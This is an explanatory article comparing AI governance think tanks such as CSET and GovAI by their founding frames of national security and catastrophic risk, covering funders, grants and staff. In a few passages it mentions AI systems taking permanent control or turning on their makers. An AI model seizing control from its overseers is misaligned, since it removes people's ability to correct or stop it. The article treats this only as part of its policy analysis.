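# National security and catastrophic risk as founding purposes of AI governance think tanks

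## What are the two founding frames, and which think tanks hold them?

AI governance think tanks study how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence, and try to get their findings to decision-makers. Founders have set them up for two different reasons. Some wanted to advise governments on security and on technological competition between states, especially the United States and China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the best-known example. Others feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted people to work on preventing it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, grew out of this concern.

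An organisation's founding frame is its initial account of what is in danger, what threatens it, and who should act. Think tanks founded to address national security and those founded to address catastrophic risk both now spend much of their time on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and on compute (the chips and computing time needed to train and run those systems). Governments are interested in compute partly because they can restrict it with export controls, which limit the sale abroad of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

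### What a think tank does

A think tank produces research and advice for decision-makers. A lobby group may also publish research, but it starts with a client or a cause and works to get a particular measure passed or blocked. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence policy think tank, does no lobbying and rules out advocacy on behalf of "any entities or interests". CSET's *Funding Policy* is stricter on paper. It bars CSET from advocating for policies at all, though CSET's publications may include a researcher's view of which actions would promote security.

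In practice, the line between think tank research and lobbying is thin. Think tanks do much of a lobbyist's work when they identify a gap in an export rule and describe how to close it. But they should not have a funder whose interests decide their conclusions in advance, which is why these organisations take care to disclose their donors. CNAS promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to publish a yearly list of everyone who gives $250 or more. CSET lists its donors by size of gift, and the smaller ones include Microsoft, Scale AI and Nvidia, which all have a stake in AI policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a younger think tank, avoids taking money from such companies by refusing all funding from for-profit organisations, according to its funding policy.

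Think tanks differ from university departments mostly in who chooses the questions. Academics answer to their disciplines, and a good paper can take years. CSET bases its agenda partly on policymakers' questions and partly on gaps its own staff notice. According to *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS does both long research projects and quick briefings for officials, and some of the work never becomes public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), in London, offers government "extra hands", as CLTR's *About* puts it.

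Some of these organisations are partly academic. CSET belongs to Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre of the University of Cambridge and only loosely a think tank. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, but it still counts articles in *Science* and *International Organization* among its achievements.

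### Four questions that separate the frames

Four questions about an organisation's statement of purpose usually show which frame it started from: what is threatened, what threatens it, what would count as success, and who should act.

In the national-security frame, AI matters chiefly for its effect on a state's safety and relative power, and in practice that state is usually the United States, facing China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt launched in October 2021, holds this frame most purely. SCSP's *What We Do* says that America's long-term competitiveness is at stake in a sharpening rivalry with China and Russia, and that success means winning "the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". In SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt said that the American government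 "cannot be a passive actor". He modeled SCSP on a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led, and Kissinger endorsed the new project.

Analysts who use the national security frame judge a state's position relative to its rivals. If American and Chinese AI systems both become twice as capable, the balance between the two countries may not change. If both countries become equally exposed to a terrible accident, the balance also stays the same, although everybody is worse off. These analysts can still care about the accident, since the frame covers a state's safety as well as its rank, but they tend to put comparison with a rival first.

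In the catastrophic-risk frame, AI matters chiefly because advanced systems could cause mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction, whoever builds them. The threat is to humanity as a whole, including people not yet born. CSER, for example, studies risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse", and includes AI among them alongside biological and environmental dangers.

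An existential risk is the extreme end of this range. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk defines an existential risk as a risk to the existence of the entire species. Many writers also include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and this wider definition is more useful for AI. It would cover AI systems taking permanent control, even if nobody died.

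The astronomer Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, said around the time of its launch that the main threats to human existence now come from people, not nature, the South China Morning Post reported. "People" here has to include careless laboratories and well-meaning engineers as well as terrorists. CLTR's examples of extreme risk include major accidents in critical infrastructure and the gradual handover of important decisions to AI, both of which could happen without an enemy.

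Success in this frame means that a disaster does not happen, which is hard to measure. A government can count its rival's chips, but nobody can observe that the chance of an unprecedented event has fallen from 3% to 2%. CLTR fairly compares its work to an insurance policy, but it is hard to persuade a minister with an urgent problem to insure against a future one. Think tanks in this frame also want a wider range of people to act. GovAI addresses governments, technology companies and "other key institutions", and CSER hopes to build a worldwide community of academics, technologists and policymakers.

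The two frames differ most clearly over race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut back on safety so as not to fall behind. People concerned mainly with national power think their country has to win the race, and may believe that any delay helps the other side. Those concerned mainly with catastrophe consider the race itself dangerous, because the winner may be whoever took the fewest precautions. Both views have merit. If a reckless government would otherwise win, being ahead could give a country time to be careful, but if both sides reason that way, neither may ever take that time.

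A third approach starts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and miserable working conditions for the people who label data. *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) calls its advocates "ethicists" for lack of a better term. They often dismiss fears of extinction as hype or as a distraction that suits technology companies.

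### One AI model, two analyses

Suppose a company finds that its new AI model can help users design a dangerous pathogen. Analysts from the two traditions would agree that this is bad, but they would start work on different problems.

The national-security analyst asks which state or group gains a new ability. An AI model may add little for a government with an established weapons programme and its own virologists, but a great deal for a terrorist group with money and no expertise. The analyst therefore wants to know who has access to the model, whether foreign spies could steal it, and whether a rival already has something as good. If only vetted American laboratories can use the model, and they use it to develop vaccines and detectors, the country may even become safer. Success would mean that adversaries lack the capability and American defenders have it. On this view, the people who should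 act are mostly officials in intelligence agencies, the defence department and whichever agency administers export controls.

The catastrophic-risk analyst asks how likely a mass-casualty event has become, whoever causes it. To use invented numbers, suppose a million people have enough training to make use of the model's help, and one in a million of them would try to cause a pandemic in any given year. That is one attempt a year. If one in a thousand attempts succeeds without the model, the world should expect one such disaster every thousand years. If the model raises the success rate to one in a hundred, the world should expect one every hundred years. Accidents would add to this risk.

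The catastrophic risk frame adds up risks regardless of nationality, so a leak from a friendly laboratory counts as much as an attack by an enemy. The vetted American programme, an asset in the national security frame, is also another place where something could go wrong. Success means reducing the total risk, and both the state and the developer that trained the model have to act.

Much of their advice would be the same. Both analysts would want the company to test the model before release, make it refuse dangerous requests and guard it against theft. Both would probably want firms that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. They would start to disagree over a foreign competitor whose model has no such safeguards. The catastrophic-risk analyst would have a strong reason to give the competitor the safeguards for free, since every unprotected model adds to the total risk.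 The national-security analyst might agree, because a pandemic would cross borders, but would first ask what else the competitor could learn from the exchange.

### The organisations

On the national-security side, CNAS long predates the present interest in AI. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both senior figures in American defence policy, founded it in 2007 to "reclaim the pragmatic center" of the security debate, according to an archived CNAS leaflet. Technology is only one of its seven research programmes, so CNAS took up AI as a new subject within its existing frame. SCSP grew directly out of an AI body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress chartered and Schmidt chaired. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the commission finished, the team behind its 756-page report carried on with money from the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic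 Innovation.

CSET opened in early 2019 to analyse what new technologies mean for national and international security. Georgetown University announced a $55 million launch grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to CSET, a later increase of $42 million brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million.

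However, funding from Open Philanthropy doesn't reliably show which frame an organisation holds. The foundation funded CSET through its programme on risks from advanced AI, and it has also funded GovAI and IAPS, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched to reduce risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS, and Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024) records a further $828,049 in April 2024.

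The two remaining organisations on the catastrophic-risk side are British. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Rees founded CSER in 2012, according to the EA Forum entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. CLTR works from Whitehall, London's government quarter, and acknowledges drawing on some ideas from effective altruism, as well as on private-sector risk management.

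RAND fits neither group neatly. It grew out of a project for the American air force, so its founding frame is military, but since 2022 it has also come to employ many people who study catastrophic risks from AI.

| Organisation | Founded | Place | Stated purpose, condensed | Main early or known funder | Founding frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | Washington, DC | Analyse emerging technologies and their implications for national and international security | Open Philanthropy | National security |
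| CNAS | 2007 | Washington, DC | Develop strong, pragmatic and principled security and defence policies | No single one; foundations, companies, individuals and government contracts | National security |
| SCSP | 2021 | Arlington, Virginia | Strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI reshapes security, economy and society | Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation | National security |
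| GovAI | 2018 | Oxford | Help institutions make better decisions about AI (current wording) | Open Philanthropy | Catastrophic risk |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge | Study and reduce risks of human extinction or civilisational collapse | Private donors, later including the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Catastrophic risk |
| CLTR | About 2019 | London | Transform global resilience to extreme risks | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Catastrophic risk |
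| IAPS | 2023 | Washington, DC, with staff elsewhere | Reduce risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI | Open Philanthropy | Catastrophic risk |
| RAND | 1948 | Santa Monica, California | Research for the public welfare and security of the United States | US Air Force | National security; mixed since 2022 |

Think tanks' stated purposes also change. IAPS began with risk reduction, and its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* now places its work "at the intersection of AI, national security, and geopolitics". GovAI now describes its central subject as the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, which could describe the work of a think tank founded on either national security or catastrophic risk.

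A think tank's employees need not share its founding frame. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its publications represent only their authors' views. CSET's policy against advocacy also leaves its researchers room to disagree. In their essay, published while both worked at CSET, Arnold and Toner urge people who fear extinction and people who fear present harms to campaign together for independent audits, incident reporting and clear rules on liability. The essay is not about competition with China. Staff also move between the camps. GovAI lists CSET and RAND among its alumni's later employers.

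## Why were CSET and GovAI founded?

The founding documents of CSET and GovAI only partly fit the labels "national security" and "catastrophic risk," respectively. Open Philanthropy funded CSET out of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, turned to those risks after researching why great powers fight each other or keep the peace.

### Open Philanthropy's case for CSET

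The $55 million launch grant dates from January 2019 and covered five years. The foundation gave its reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Put in order, the argument is this:

1. If AI research keeps progressing quickly, people will call on governments more and more often to act, for example by funding research or regulating companies.
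2. What governments do could greatly change AI's benefits and risks, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Good advice will therefore be valuable.
3. Officials in national security and foreign policy often think too much about technological superiority.
4. Superiority is not the same as security. It does nothing to reduce accidents or to deal with "emergent effects", which arise when the parts of a system interact. An arms race is one example, and another is a first strike by a country that expects to lose its weapons if it waits.
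5. Some of the most important risks from advanced AI are accidents or emergent effects, and a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.
6. Officials who take these risks seriously could therefore help to reduce them, and CSET's team was unusually well placed to advise such officials.

So the foundation launched a national-security think tank partly to correct the thinking of the national-security community. It made this case without mentioning China.

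The last step seems the weakest. An official who learns how AI systems fail may become more careful, but he could also learn from the same briefing how much military power AI offers, and want more of it sooner. Open Philanthropy in effect responded by trying to pick the right advisers. It considered CSET's director, Jason Matheny, "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and had also worked for years in global health. The foundation believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

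### Danzig's "Technology Roulette"

Open Philanthropy took the third and fourth steps from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. CNAS published his report, *Technology Roulette*, in May 2018. Danzig accepts that the American military should try to stay ahead of every possible adversary, but he argues that people expect too much safety from being ahead.

Deterrence, the usual defence of superiority, doesn't prevent accidents, because it only works on people who are deciding whether to attack. Danzig adds that other countries almost always copy a new military technology soon after it appears, and that their safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded than America's. Each American advance therefore leads to more complex and dangerous systems in the hands of less careful owners, and these systems then interact. He expects progress towards superiority to raise the risk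 of losing control, though he doesn't think anyone can reliably estimate by how much.

Danzig defines emergent effects as attributes that appear in a system as a whole but not in any single component. His main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War, which *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (Breaking Defense, 2018) retells, drawing on an interview with him. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation let the great powers of 1914 deploy huge armies quickly, which put pressure on each government to strike before its rivals did. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia but not France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Cyber weapons can create similar pressure to strike early, because each is built to exploit a particular flaw in the target's software and becomes useless once the target repairs it.

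Defence officials often reply that a human will always make the final decision. Danzig thinks this offers little protection, and less over time, because the human usually sees only what the machine shows him. Breaking Defense cited a Patriot missile battery during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computer misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operators failed to override it in time, and both airmen died.

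Danzig wants the US armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems that fail less badly and recover faster. He also wants the United States to help its opponents control their own technology through shared reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties, since a pathogen or computer virus that escapes from a rival's laboratory could do as much harm to Americans as to anyone else.

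People concerned about catastrophic risk would readily accept the conclusion of this national-security argument, but they would probably find the argument incomplete. Danzig worried mostly about error in complicated military systems and treated a machine that turns on its makers as an extreme case, while many people who fear advanced AI see that case as the main one.

Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for the report. In August 2017 it gave CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy explained that it agreed with many of his concerns and thought he was a particularly good person to spread them in the security world. It later added $400,352 for more outreach and credited the first grant with allowing him to produce the report. The ideas were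 Danzig's own, since he wrote the draft before the grant, but when Open Philanthropy cited him in 2019, it was citing a view it already held and had paid to circulate. It disclosed in a footnote that it had funded outreach about the report.

In the report, Danzig also reprinted a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting a new research programme. Its questions include how long a rival state or terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, how foreign intelligence services might misread the programme, and whether defences could be developed before or alongside offensive uses. The bluntest question is whether "we" would regret having developed the technology if somebody leaked, stole or copied it. An official who cared only about superiority would have little reason to ask that. Matheny was asking it in government, months before CSET existed.

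### The foundation's doubts

Open Philanthropy published its reservations about the grant alongside its reasons for making it. It thought the grant might be premature, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and useful advice would be hard to give. It also expected a new organisation to run into unforeseen problems.

Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET would do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and prompting regulation too early. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant and directed the foundation's work on AI governance, explained why in the 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that it is unclear whether reaching a goal would be good or bad.

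Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, which has an expected value of 40 units. If 20 of those 60 percentage points are instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. A funder who reasons this way will often prefer to fund research and advice, which CSET offered, rather than a campaign for a particular law.

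Open Philanthropy's last reservation was about Matheny himself. It wrote that if he left, it "would need to reconsider" its support. He left, and by August 2021 Dewey Murdick, a member of the founding team, was running CSET. Open Philanthropy made its second-largest grant to CSET that month. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first funding had been a risk and the new funding was a validation.

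### How much money CSET received

Published totals for CSET differ by several million dollars. Open Philanthropy lists three grants totaling $101.92 million: the original $55 million, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August 2021. CSET described the last grant as a $42 million increase when it reported a total above $100 million.

The $97 million figure reported in the press is probably $55 million plus $42 million, leaving out the January 2021 grant. The gap of about $3 million between CSET's $42 million and Open Philanthropy's $38.92 million is harder to explain, and neither organisation did so when announcing the grant. Other donors also complicate the totals. For example, CSET says the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation committed $5 million over five years to research on AI and cybersecurity. The best figure for Open Philanthropy's giving is $101.92 million, because it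 comes from Open Philanthropy's own list of grants.

### What CSET told the public

The university's 2019 publicity revealed little about the foundation's reasons for funding CSET. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* promised analysis of "the national security implications of emerging technologies" and mentioned hazards and new risks in general terms, but not catastrophe. The foundation's own announcement, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019), explained equally little, although it linked to the full grant page. CSET's staff had reviewed that page before publication, so they knew what the foundation hoped the grant would achieve.

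In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny said CSET would start with AI because policymakers wanted more analysis of it than think tanks could supply. He described three streams of work. The first would compare countries' standing in AI using data on investment, publications and hardware. The second would cover how talent and knowledge move, including trade policy and protection against theft. The third would cover how AI interacts with other technologies, such as cyber weapons, and how competing nations can "avoid technological accidents and strategic miscalculation".

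That last phrase is very close to Danzig's accidents and emergent effects. CSET's public programme therefore included the funder's central concern from the beginning, but listed it last, after competitiveness and talent. Matheny also played down the more dramatic fears, saying that current AI systems were too primitive to lead to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and that people should worry about how easily the systems break. This was a fair description of the technology in 2019. But a sensible director would have said the same to a Washington audience whatever he thought about the longer term, so the interview is better evidence of CSET's plans than of Matheny's private views.

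### How GovAI began

GovAI grew out of a research group on the global politics of AI that Dafoe started at Yale in 2016. According to GovAI, a Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017, and the centre in 2018. The centre was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute known for its work on existential risk.

Dafoe had worked on great-power peace at Yale, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. He studied the causes of the "liberal peace", the tendency of liberal democracies not to fight one another, and reputation and honour as motives for war. A government may fight over something of little value because its leaders fear that backing down would make them look weak. This work is relevant to AI because similar motives could drive a race to develop it. Two governments might both prefer to develop a dangerous technology slowly, but still race because neither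 can trust the other to hold back or bear to be seen falling behind.

In his talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe defined the problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" for the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Unlike Matheny, he did not start from one country's position. He also said that people can pay attention to a risk without thinking it probable or thinking the technology bad on balance.

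The fear of catastrophe is explicit in *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's summary of an early $276,000 grant. The institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The summary cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. It also argues that avoiding the worst risks will take institutions that do not yet exist, and that academics had done very little to design them.

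In response, Dafoe proposed research aimed at preventing a catastrophe. Its subject was largely the behaviour of states, and it would have fit in a department of security studies. He planned to examine Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI companies, and ways to verify international agreements on AI. He also wanted to identify properties of AI systems that might shape how states approach them.

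GovAI left Oxford in 2021 for an administrative reason. Its staff explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior post, and the university would not let him hold both jobs. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group since Yale, became acting director, and Dafoe stayed on as president. Garfinkel said the new advisory board also included Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Helen Toner of CSET.

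GovAI was much smaller than CSET. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Open Philanthropy figure matches the sum of two grants listed in the foundation's own *Centre for the Governance of AI*, $450,000 and $2,537,600. It excludes payments to Yale and Oxford for Dafoe's research before the centre was established, which bring Open Philanthropy's total to about $3.7 million.

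### One purpose or two?

A single funder may have paid for both CSET and GovAI to serve the same end, with CSET working through Washington. Or CSET may have had its own security purpose from the start, and the funder happened to favor its likely results.

The funder's records favour the first reading. Muehlhauser's 2020 post puts both organisations under the goal of improving the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He listed GovAI under research and building the field, and CSET under advice and training for governments. He opened the post with a precedent from 1991, when two American foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then wrote the law under which America helped to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.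 In that case, too, philanthropists paid security experts to advise politicians, which lowered the risk of catastrophe. According to Good Ventures, the grantmaking foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, the funder also described CSET as a think tank "incubated" by its support.

The grants themselves show how early the same foundation was supporting Danzig, Dafoe and then CSET.

| Date | Recipient | For | Amount |
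|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Yale University | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI | $299,320 |
| August 2017 | CNAS | Danzig's manuscript and outreach | $260,000 |
| 2018 | CNAS | Danzig's further outreach | $400,352 |
| 2018 | University of Oxford | Dafoe's research | About $430,000 |
| January 2019 | Georgetown University | Launch of CSET | $55,000,000 |
| May 2020 | GovAI, within Oxford | General support | $450,000 |
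| January 2021 | CSET | General support | $8,000,000 |
| August 2021 | CSET | General support | $38,920,000 |
| By July 2022 | GovAI | Research and training | $2,537,600 |

Open Philanthropy gave CSET about 27 times as much as it gave Dafoe and GovAI combined. It said CSET's launch grant was large partly because starting a new centre takes a long commitment, and CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021. The difference in funding therefore does not prove that Open Philanthropy thought the Washington route was 27 times as promising.

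CSET's own statements support the second reading. Matheny said he wanted to give officials the analysis he had lacked as an official, which is reason enough to found a think tank without a theory of catastrophe. GovAI adopted its funder's vocabulary. Anderljung's *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report* gave its focus as the political challenges of transformative AI, a term Matheny did not use in his launch interview. CSET's funding also left it a good deal of freedom. Both 2021 grants were for general support, and Murdick said that Open Philanthropy's funding let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

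The foundation did not require its grantees to agree with it, either. Muehlhauser wrote that it would fund useful work whether or not the grantee had any interest in transformative AI. Its leaders Berger and Oehlsen later confirmed this in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recalling that it had funded many groups that disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them. If so, the foundation's motive for funding a group is poor evidence of the group's own motives.

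The first reading is therefore right about Open Philanthropy, and the second is mostly right about CSET. CSET's founding frame was national security, because its leaders described what was at stake and who should act in those terms. But they used Danzig's version, in which a country can be ahead of all its rivals and still be in danger. CSET's director had already asked at IARPA whether his own inventions might be regretted, so he did not need to learn this from a foundation. The catastrophic risk label is more secure for GovAI, because its founder, host institute and funders all gave extreme risk as a reason for the work.

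Knowing who first proposed CSET would help to settle how far its purpose was its own, but Open Philanthropy's grant page doesn't include this information. If Matheny brought the foundation a plan he had already made, the second reading becomes stronger. If the foundation wanted a security think tank and looked for someone to run it, fear of catastrophe shaped CSET more than its public statements suggest.

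## Whom did each organisation hire and train?

CSET opened in 2019 with staff who mostly had established careers in intelligence, defence, law or data science. GovAI, by contrast, took in people who were often new to AI governance, gave them three months or a year to do research, and expected many of them to leave for jobs elsewhere. An organisation's hires are decent evidence of what it counts as expertise, although budget and location also affect who is available.

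### CSET's founding team

Open Philanthropy described eight members of the founding team when it published its reasons for the launch grant.

| Name | Post at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director | Head of IARPA |
| Dewey Murdick | Director of Data Science | IARPA; chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security; Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| William Hannas | Lead Analyst | CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology; professor of Chinese |
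| Helen Toner | Director of Strategy and Plans | Open Philanthropy; research on Chinese AI in Beijing |
| Tessa Baker | Director of Operations | Business research at Gartner; consultant to federal agencies |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty Fellow | Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished Fellow | National Security Council; 15 years as a military appeals judge |
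| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior Fellow | Cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon; Harvard |

Five of the eight had held senior government posts, and Tessa Baker had advised agencies from outside. Nobody on the list was known mainly for building AI systems, though Murdick had led machine-learning research. Matheny said in The Washington Post's *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) that technologists and policymakers don't always consider the details of each other's fields, and most of his first colleagues came from policy.

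Toner wrote in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the centre had always tried to combine data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise. CSET's recent work on Chinese military purchasing shows why the combination is useful. The People's Liberation Army issues its tender documents and contract records in Chinese. Researchers need the language to read them, data skills to collect and sort the thousands of records that show which companies usually win contracts, and knowledge of defence to judge what the purchases are for. CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards and found newer vendors supplying the army alongside its traditional state-owned contractors.

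Data skills can serve either founding purpose, national security or catastrophic risk. CSET's data team also built the Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters so that users can see which topics are growing. CSET's researchers have used it to study Chinese technology and to measure how much research scientists do on AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner called the data team unique among think tanks and said that RAND and others had since adopted parts of CSET's approach. As director, Toner has reason to praise her own staff, but the contract study would have been very hard to do without them.

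Hannas's skills were more specialised. He had taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the government, and then became the main analyst of Chinese science in the CIA's open-source branch, which works from published material. Analysts who can't read Chinese have to rely on what others translate, which tends to be whatever is already famous abroad. Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang similarly argued in 2025 that Western observers, impressed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, had come to believe that large statistical models were China's only path to human-level AI, when Chinese researchers were seriously pursuing several others.

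Hannas was still CSET's Lead Analyst that year, when he testified to a Senate committee about how China acquires foreign technology. A team built around that speciality will tend to look for theft and rivalry, and will probably find them. This tendency comes from the speciality rather than from knowing Chinese, since someone with equally good Chinese could read what Chinese scientists write about accidents instead.

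Government experience helped CSET know what officials could use. One of its stated goals was to write reports and briefings with practical options for particular policy communities, which is easier for people who have sat through such briefings. Government experience also gave CSET credibility. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny, in what it called "effectively reference checks", and concluded that they respected him.

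The foundation thought that national-security officials focused too much on technological superiority, yet it funded a think tank staffed largely by former national-security officials. The plan could work only if the people it hired had the standing of insiders but did not share that focus. Some of their specialities fit this plan quite well. Sulmeyer had worked at the Pentagon on strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China, which means keeping any of them from believing it has to strike first. Buchanan's first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, is about how one state's defensive intrusions into foreign networks can look to the other side like preparations for an attack. Both subjects are close to what Danzig meant by emergent effects.

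CSET got part of its technical expertise by funding outside researchers. According to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), Toner ran a programme of technical research grants worth several million dollars, which supported projects including a Stanford laboratory's work on measuring the reliability of machine-learning systems. The grants let CSET learn from AI safety researchers without having to persuade them to move to Washington and write policy briefs.

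### CSET's directors

Matheny stayed at CSET for about two years. In early 2021 he left for the White House, where he held three titles at once, all concerned with technology and national security, FedScoop reported. He became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. Murdick replaced him at CSET, at first as interim director, and led a staff of about 60, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. He has since moved to another part of Georgetown to study how students can work with AI.

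Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025. CSET still called her interim when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but CSET's *Helen Toner*, which lists her work up to August 2026, and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* both call her simply Executive Director. This suggests that the appointment has become permanent, although CSET had sometimes left out "interim" before.

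Each new director of CSET has had weaker ties to the intelligence world than the last. Matheny had run an intelligence agency's research, and Murdick was a data scientist with a long government career. Toner's biography lists no government post. She has a master's degree in security studies and has advised cabinet officials, but she came to CSET from a foundation. The centre has kept ties with former officials in other ways, such as through the advisory board it launched in October 2025. The board's six founding members include Alan Estevez, a former Under Secretary of Commerce.

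### GovAI's fellows and scholars

GovAI had fewer established experts to choose from, because nobody in 2018 had the twenty years of experience in governing advanced AI that many analysts had in studying foreign militaries. It therefore looked for promising people and trained them.

GovAI's main programme is the three-month Seasonal Fellowship. Fellows carry out a supervised research project of their choice, attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts, and meet people who already work in the field. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) described the intake as early-stage researchers and people new to AI governance, but also noted more applications from mid- and late-career professionals. In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts in London and its first in Washington.

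| Year | Applications | Seasonal fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |
| 2026 (plan) | | About 100 | |

The number of fellows for 2023 is calculated from GovAI's statement that 36 was a 50% increase. The last column is only a rough guide because people may apply in one year for a cohort that starts in the next.

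GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives two figures for the number of fellows that year, 81 in the main text and "a record seventy-four" in Garfinkel's opening note, without explaining the difference. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it matches two percentages GovAI reported. GovAI reported a 125% increase over 2024, when it had 36 fellows, which gives exactly 81. It also described its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%, but the increase would be about 35% if the 2025 figure were 74.

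Fellowship applications to GovAI rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024 and then nearly doubled. GovAI took the first jump as a sign of growing interest in the field, which is surely part of the explanation. But applying takes little commitment, and publicity may also have contributed to such a steep rise. With so many applicants, GovAI now accepts fewer than one in 200, so its staff's judgement of who is promising matters a great deal.

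GovAI's Research Scholar programme offers one-year visiting posts and supported 15 scholars in 2025. Scholars have more freedom than fellows and time to specialise in subjects ranging from British and European AI policy to risk management and the national-security implications of AI. The programme also works as a long job trial, and GovAI gave permanent research posts to three former scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Sophie Williams and John Halstead, in a year when its research team grew from 11 people to 17. Halstead now leads its work on modelling threats.

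Rebecca Hersman was one of GovAI's new scholars in 2025. Someone of that name previously directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, but GovAI's report has no biography to confirm that she is the same person. If she is, GovAI has begun to recruit the kind of senior official that CSET started with.

GovAI's leaders have mostly been academics in politics and related subjects. Dafoe was a political scientist. Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale before taking a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, and Valerie Belu, who runs the talent programmes, has an Oxford doctorate in politics. The affiliates listed in GovAI's *Team* include political scientists, a philosopher who also works in computer science, and Eric Drexler, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI's biographies, none of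 the five senior leaders has a background in defence or intelligence. The only government post listed is a secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, held by Markus Anderljung, the director of policy and research.

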